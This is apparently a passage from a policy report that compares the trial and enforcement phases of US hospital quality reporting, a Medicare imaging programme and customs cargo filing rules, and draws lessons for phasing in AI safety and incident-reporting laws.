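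Default values have no equivalent for incidents either, because a regulator cannot fill in an average for a theft of model weights that nobody reported. But a similar rule could work for deployment checks. From 2026, an importer without real emissions data must use default values with a mark-up, so failing to measure emissions usually costs more than measuring them. A regulator could likewise treat a missing safety test as a failed one and require the strictest safeguards until the developer supplies a result. This would give the developer a reason to run the test even without a fine.

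Not every government needs its own trial phase. The United Kingdom will introduce a carbon border charge on 1 January 2027 without one, according to the European Commission. Many foreign producers have already learned to measure their emissions for the EU, so British importers should find the data easier to get. New York will benefit similarly from California's AI law, but only from the public documents, not the incident reports.

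A regulator learns less from a trial phase when reports are rare. The Commission could correct its form within months because thousands of companies kept making the same mistakes. An AI regulator that receives three reports a year will not discover errors like the confusion between kilograms and tonnes until a real emergency. It could send every frontier developer the same invented incident and ask for a practice report. Developers would have no secrets to protect. If half of them concluded that the incident was not reportable, the regulator would know which definition to rewrite.

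## Hospitals, medical imaging and cargo: three American trial periods and how they ended

The trial periods of three older American schemes have ended. Hospitals published data on their care voluntarily until Medicare, the public health insurer for older Americans, began paying less to those that did not report. Customs officials collected advance data on sea cargo for a year without penalties, then enforced the rule in steps. A programme to reduce inappropriate medical scans was tested for four years before Medicare withdrew the programme's rules.

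### Hospital data before and after the payment cut

In December 2002, hospital associations and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, launched a voluntary scheme to publish how well hospitals treated heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. Its ten measures covered basic steps, such as giving heart attack patients aspirin on arrival. Industry representatives said more than 1,700 hospitals had pledged to take part. When the first figures appeared in October 2003, only 415 hospitals had data for at least one measure, according to AAPC, an organisation for medical billing staff. Tom Scully, who ran CMS, said he was "extremely disappointed" and warned that reporting might become compulsory.

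Congress instead passed a law in December 2003 that kept reporting voluntary but reduced the yearly increase in Medicare rates by 0.4 percentage points for hospitals that did not report. In February 2004, CMS (2004) counted 1,407 hospitals with data on at least one measure, though only 492 covered all three conditions. The new law set a higher standard, which 1,034 hospitals, about a quarter of those eligible, met in May, according to CMS (2004). By the August deadline, 3,839 of the 3,906 eligible hospitals (98.3%) had met it, as CMS announced in *Nearly All Eligible Hospitals Are Reporting Quality of Care Data* (2004).

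The penalty was small but almost impossible to escape. Medicare pays the hospitals itself and can see which have filed, so p in the incentive formula was close to 1. A hypothetical hospital that received $100 million a year from Medicare for inpatient care would have lost about $400,000.

Most hospitals also had the data already. *Hospital Quality Data* (2006), a Government Accountability Office audit, found that about 82% of the hospitals in Medicare held accreditation from a private body and had been sending it data on the same measures since 2002. Yet only about one hospital in ten had published anything by October 2003. The main obstacle was therefore probably that hospitals had little reason to publish figures that might embarrass them, rather than the paperwork. A modest payment was enough to change that. The result is less encouraging for rules that require companies to collect new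 information.

CMS introduced its accuracy standard a year after its filing standard, so inaccurate data cost hospitals nothing in the first year. From the second year, a hospital kept its full payment only if auditors agreed with at least 80% of the entries they checked. Each quarter, the auditors re-extracted the data from five of each hospital's patient records. The median hospital scored above 90% in the first half of 2004, and about nine in ten hospitals passed.

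The trial year also showed that, for between a quarter and a third of hospitals, five records were too few to tell a pass from a fail. CMS still used the 80% threshold for payments, and it agreed to improve its checks only after GAO's audit.

A hospital could also leave out its worst cases with little risk. CMS had no regular process for finding missing records and did not ask hospitals to certify that their data were complete. It had twice compared hospitals' submissions with their Medicare bills, but this left out patients with other insurance, and the second time CMS looked only for hospitals that had submitted nothing in a quarter. The 98.3% therefore measures how many hospitals filed, whether or not their data were complete.

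Congress later raised the payment cut to two percentage points. In October 2007, when the full yearly payment increase was 3.3%, CMS (2007) said that the vast majority of hospitals were still reporting.

### What payment for results added

For eight years, hospitals could publish very poor scores and still receive full payment from Medicare. In October 2012, after an experiment with volunteer hospitals, Medicare began basing part of its payments to all general hospitals on their results.

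The experiment began in 2003 in a hospital network called Premier. In its first two years, the best 20% of the participating hospitals received bonuses. Lindenauer and colleagues (2007) compared 207 of the participants with 406 hospitals that published the same measures but could not earn a bonus. Over two years, the 207 participants improved more on all four of the study's combined scores. After adjusting for where each hospital started and other differences, the researchers attributed an improvement of 2.6% to 4.1% to the bonuses.

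Among hospitals that could earn bonuses, the overall score rose by 16.1% in the fifth that had started lowest and by 1.9% in the fifth that had started highest. All 613 hospitals were publishing their data, so the study can measure the effect of adding bonuses but not the effect of publication itself.

In *The Effect Of Pay-For-Performance In Hospitals*, Werner, Kolstad and colleagues (2011) followed 260 of the participating hospitals for five years and compared each with three similar hospitals outside the experiment. The participants did better on average for the first three years, and more than half of them reached high scores, compared with fewer than a third of the others. By 2008, the hospitals that only published their results had caught up, and there was no significant difference between the groups. The bonuses may therefore have made hospitals improve sooner but not by more in the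 end.

Werner and colleagues found that the bonuses had the largest effect in areas where hospitals faced little competition. This fits the idea that publication works by letting patients compare hospitals. Where patients had few alternatives, a bad score did a hospital little harm, so the bonuses added more to its incentive to improve.

The national scheme that followed could raise or lower a hospital's Medicare payments by up to 1% at first. Ryan, Krinsky and colleagues (2017), in *Changes in Hospital Quality Associated with Hospital Value-Based Purchasing*, studied its first four years. They compared hospitals in the scheme with critical access hospitals, a group that Medicare pays differently and left out of it. Treatment and patients' experience did not improve significantly more in the hospitals that faced bonuses and penalties. The study's estimates for deaths within 30 days of admission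 were as follows:

| Condition | Estimated effect on the death rate, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | −0.28 | −1.72 to +1.15 |
| Heart failure | −0.21 | −0.53 to +0.11 |
| Pneumonia | −0.43 | −0.71 to −0.15 |

Only the result for pneumonia was statistically significant. The range for heart attacks was so wide that the scheme could have saved many lives or none. Some of the study's comparisons relied on very small control groups, one with only 31 hospitals.

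Critics also questioned the choice of controls. In their letter to the journal, *Hospital Quality and Hospital Value-Based Purchasing*, Long, Poyer and colleagues (2017) argued that comparing the scheme's participants with critical access hospitals made the analysis invalid. Medicare pays critical access hospitals according to their own costs, so they may respond differently to other changes in health care. But a national scheme leaves few ordinary hospitals outside it to serve as controls instead. A government that wants to know what penalties add should introduce them in some places, or for some companies, before others.

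Other evidence suggests a small effect. GAO found that most hospitals gained or lost less than half a percent a year and that most trends in quality had not shifted noticeably. Hospital officials told the auditors that the scheme had reinforced work already under way but had not led to major changes. A later study, *Combined impact of Medicare’s hospital pay for performance programs*, examined this scheme together with two others and found no consistent improvement. Only one of 13 death rates fell significantly, and further checks did not confirm that result.

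CMS's next administrator, Mark McClellan, had called payment incentives for reporting "nearly 100 percent effective" in 2004. They did work for reporting, which a hospital's management can order within weeks. Lowering the death rate is harder because it takes staff and equipment, and avoiding a half-percent penalty may not save a hospital enough to pay for them. Legislators planning AI laws that penalise failure to report first and unsafe models later should therefore not assume that the second stage will go well because the first did.

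### Four years of testing for medical scans

Congress created the imaging programme in 2014. Before ordering certain scans for a Medicare patient, including CT, MRI and PET scans, a clinician would have to consult "appropriate use criteria", which the American College of Cardiology's *CMS Pauses AUC Program For Advanced Diagnostic Imaging, Rescinds Current Regulations* (2023) describes as evidence-based guidelines for choosing the scan most likely to help. The duty involved several steps:

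1. The doctor ordering the scan checked the criteria in approved software.
2. The doctor passed the result to the radiologist or clinic performing the scan.
3. The radiologist or clinic added codes about the consultation to the bill for Medicare.
4. Once penalties began, Medicare would refuse to pay a bill that lacked the right information.

The ordering doctor thus controlled whether the consultation happened, but a radiologist in another practice could go unpaid for a correctly performed scan because the doctor had skipped a step or forgotten to pass on the result. Noridian's *Appropriate Use Criteria (AUC) Program for Advanced Diagnostic Imaging Services*, a Medicare contractor's billing guide, lists 25 procedure codes and a set of two-letter codes. The two-letter code MH meant that the radiologist did not know whether the doctor had consulted the criteria.

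On 1 January 2020, after a voluntary phase, CMS started an "educational and operations testing period". Clinicians had to consult the criteria and report that they had done so, but Medicare paid their claims even if they didn't. The period was almost strictly reporting-only, and CMS planned to end it after a year.

The pandemic arrived within weeks, and CMS extended the test through 2021. It then decided that penalties would start on 1 January 2023 or on the first 1 January after the public health emergency ended, whichever was later. The emergency ended in May 2023, so penalties were due to start on 1 January 2024. On that day, CMS instead paused the programme and withdrew its regulations, according to CMS's *Appropriate Use Criteria Program*.

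The timetable depended on the end of the pandemic, which would give hospitals more time and staff but would not make billing software work. A trigger based on the share of bills with correct codes would have measured readiness and forced CMS to confront the problem earlier.

CMS said it stopped because the claims-based reporting requirements were difficult to operate, according to APS's *2024 Update* (2024), a notice from a medical billing company. They were difficult because doctors' offices, hospitals and radiology practices often use separate computer systems, and the information had to pass intact through every transfer between them to reach the bill. CMS could not solve this by giving people more time to practise.

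Doctors had also fought the programme for years. The Texas Medical Association's *Medicare Sunsets Beleaguered Appropriate Use Criteria Program* calls the programme's requirements burdensome, costly and duplicative. The association represents doctors who would have had to meet them, so its complaint is not neutral, but CMS's explanation supports part of it.

The test succeeded in one sense, since CMS discovered that the system did not work before any radiologist lost a payment. But CMS took a long time, four years, to learn this. Practices that bought software and trained staff in 2020 spent the money for nothing, so the withdrawal rewarded those that had waited. The EU's late deferral of its high-risk rules had the same effect.

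The programme's legal status is also unsettled. CMS calls the withdrawal a pause for "reevaluation" but gives no end date. The agency can withdraw its own regulations but cannot repeal the 2014 law that required them. It has also stopped approving the software the programme depended on. In February 2024, six weeks after the change took effect, CMS's *Appropriate Use Criteria for Advanced Diagnostic Imaging Policy Update* (2024) notified the contractors that process Medicare's bills.

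A testing period can easily go on for too long because nobody ever has to defend a bad decision. Starting the penalties would have cost radiologists money, and cancelling the programme in 2021 would have meant telling Congress that its plan had failed, whereas another extension upset hardly anyone. South Korea's science ministry has promised at least a year without AI fines, and it will face a similar choice when that year ends in January 2027.

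A legislature could make extensions harder by requiring the agency to publish, before each one, the share of reports that were correct and the changes it plans to make. It could also set a date on which the reporting duty lapses unless the agency has begun enforcing it. An agency that values the programme would then have a reason to fix it, and companies would not have to keep complying with a rule that nobody expects to last.

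### Cargo filings: a year of restraint

The customs rule arose from fears that terrorists could hide a weapon in a shipping container. A 2006 law required the government to collect more data on cargo before it sailed for the United States. The resulting rule, known as "10+2", requires importers to file ten pieces of information at least 24 hours before loading, including the manufacturer, the buyer and the country of origin. Shipping companies provide two more: a plan showing where each container sits on the ship and messages about containers' movements.

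The rule took effect on 26 January 2009. US Customs and Border Protection promised to "show restraint in enforcing the rule" for the first year, according to the trade magazine Logistics Management. The promise covered only importers that were making a good-faith effort and satisfactory progress. Korea's deferral of AI fines has no such condition.

During the year, customs issued monthly progress reports showing how many filings it had accepted, rejected and received on time, according to GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2010). These usually went to the broker or other agent who filed for the importer. Only certain members of a voluntary security programme received reports directly, and theirs included details of individual filings. Other importers complained that monthly totals made it hard to trace their mistakes, though the system sent an error message for each rejected filing. Officials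 also held 35 public meetings around the country between December 2008 and December 2009.

One concession proved largely unnecessary during the year. Customs had expected importers to struggle with six of the ten items, so it let them give a range of possible answers for four and send the other two late. The share of filings that used these options fell from 11% in September 2009 to 2% in January 2010. Most importers who claimed them did so incorrectly or did not need them.

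Many importers nevertheless seem to have waited for the deadline. Based on GAO's totals, importers sent about 99,000 filings a week in the last four months or so of the penalty-free year and about 182,000 a week in the 20 weeks after it. Trade was recovering from a recession at the time, but not nearly fast enough to explain an increase of more than 80%.

### From letters to holds to damages

At the end of the first year, in January 2010, Customs extended the delay in fines but started to hold some shipments that had no filing. In April it began writing to importers that appeared not to comply, and in June it allowed its local offices to hold every shipment without a filing. FreightWaves' *One year later, ISF has unfinished business* reported that the agency had planned to start claiming damages in the last quarter of 2010. Customs did not do so until July 2013.

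| Period | Main enforcement | US-bound shipments with a filing |
|---|---|---|
| July 2010 | Letters and holds | 86% |
| January 2012 to June 2013 | Holds | about 96% |
| End of 2013 | More holds, plus damages claims | about 98% |
| End of 2015 | Holds and damages claims | 99% |

GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2017) reports the later filing rates. They hardly changed in the 18 months before July 2013, and customs officials suspected that some importers had become complacent. Over the next six months, the share of shipments without a filing fell from about 4% to 2%.

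Customs could claim damages of $5,000 for a late filing but rarely did. Between July 2013 and the end of 2015 it made only 67 claims, against 20 importers and 12 shipping companies. From May 2014 to June 2016, an office could claim damages only after documenting three earlier violations, warning the importer each time and getting approval from headquarters. Customs held shipments far more often, stopping about 181,000 from 2012 to 2015, or roughly one in five of those that arrived without an accepted filing. An importer with Christmas toys stuck in port in December may well have feared the delay more than the $5,000.

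Comparisons between ports also suggest that holds mattered more than damages. GAO estimated that the national filing rate was 1.7 percentage points higher 30 days after full enforcement began than on the day before. But at two ports whose local office relied mainly on damages claims, the rate stayed at about 95%. A port whose office generally took no action had the lowest rate of the ports GAO examined, yet filing rose there too after July 2013. Importers there may have been responding to the national announcement without knowing that their local office was not enforcing the rule. GAO cautions that it could not measure all the other factors that might have affected the rates.

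Accuracy is harder to judge, because the customs computer could spot a missing field or a duplicate much more easily than a false answer. An importer that named the wrong factory in a valid format would normally have passed. After the first year, customs rejected only 2.5% of filings as inaccurate or incomplete, according to FreightWaves. More than a quarter of the filings rejected in early 2010 were duplicates of ones already on file.

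Customs also took until January 2011, two years after the rule took effect, to add the importers' data to its main formula for national-security risk, according to GAO. It put ships' cargo plans to use sooner. Over 12 weeks in 2010, officials used them to find 1,050 loaded containers that did not appear on any cargo list.

### Filings that customs never enforced

Two parts of the rule stayed in the penalty-free phase for years, and they are more informative than the national success rate.

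Cargo that only passes through the United States requires a shorter filing of five items. The rule sometimes made a shipping company responsible for the filing even though another firm had booked the space and knew what was in the container. Customs decided it would be wrong to penalise a company that lacked the information, so it did not enforce the requirement. In July 2010, 24% of these shipments had a filing. The share reached 68% in 2012 and 80% in 2015, still far below the rate for US-bound cargo.

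The increase shows that many companies eventually comply without a penalty, at least when the filing resembles one they already make. We cannot use the gap to measure exactly how much enforcement adds, because confusion over who had to file also lowered the rate. In July 2016, more than seven years after the rule took effect, customs proposed moving responsibility for filing to the company with the best access to the information.

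The messages about containers' movements posed a different problem, because customs does not know how many it should have received. It receives up to 30 million a month but has no access to shipping companies' private computer systems. By 2015 it had made no damages claims over missing messages. GAO recommended that customs at least act when its officers notice a gap by chance, for instance when a container arrives from Guatemala in late April and its last message dates from early March. A regulator could likewise act when it learns of an unreported AI incident from the press or a whistleblower.

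### Why two schemes reached enforcement

The comparison that follows is an inference from three cases, which differ in many ways besides the ones listed here.

| | Hospital data | Medical scans | US-bound cargo |
|---|---|---|---|
| First consequence of not reporting | Lower payments, within a year of the law | None | Holds after one year, damages after four and a half |
| Who had the information | The hospital | The doctor ordering the scan | The importer and its suppliers |
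| Who would pay | The hospital | The provider performing the scan | The importer |
| Was the information new? | Most hospitals already collected it | Yes, with new software and codes | Partly; four of the ten items also appear on later customs forms |

A fixed end date probably helped the hospital scheme, where Congress wrote the payment cut into the law and left CMS little room for delay. But it does not explain why the cargo scheme reached enforcement and the imaging programme did not. Customs missed its own dates for damages claims by almost three years, but still reached enforcement because it could use milder measures in the meantime, such as writing a letter or holding a container for a day. In the imaging programme, CMS could only pay the whole bill or refuse it, which made each postponement easier to justify.

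Cost explains less about how these programmes ended than the doctors' complaints suggest. Customs estimated that the cargo rule would cost between $890 million and $7 billion a year, and one importer told GAO that it had 23 people abroad teaching suppliers about the filing. The rule survived anyway. GHY's *U.S. Importer Security Filing (ISF)*, a customs broker's guide updated in August 2026, lists damages of $5,000 per violation. Fear of terrorism gave customs political support that the programme on unnecessary scans never had.

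Feedback may have mattered more. An importer whose filing failed got an error message and could correct the filing before the ship arrived. Hospitals received the results of their audits. But during the imaging test, Medicare paid bills regardless of their codes, so a radiologist could not tell from payment alone whether the codes were right.

The clearest difference is whether the law put the penalty on the party that had the information. It did for hospitals and, for the most part, for importers of US-bound cargo, who can refuse to buy from suppliers that don't provide the data. It did not for scans. The cargo rule is a partial test of this explanation because customs ran two kinds of filing under it at the same time. Customs enforced the filings for which the importer could get the information and gave up on those for which the responsible company often could not.

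An AI law could repeat this mistake with companies that build on another developer's model and cannot see its logs. If a bank faced a fine for failing to explain a strange refusal by its lending tool, regulators might think the fine too unfair to impose, and the trial period could last as long as the one for scans. Instead, the bank could report what it saw, and the model's developer could report the cause.
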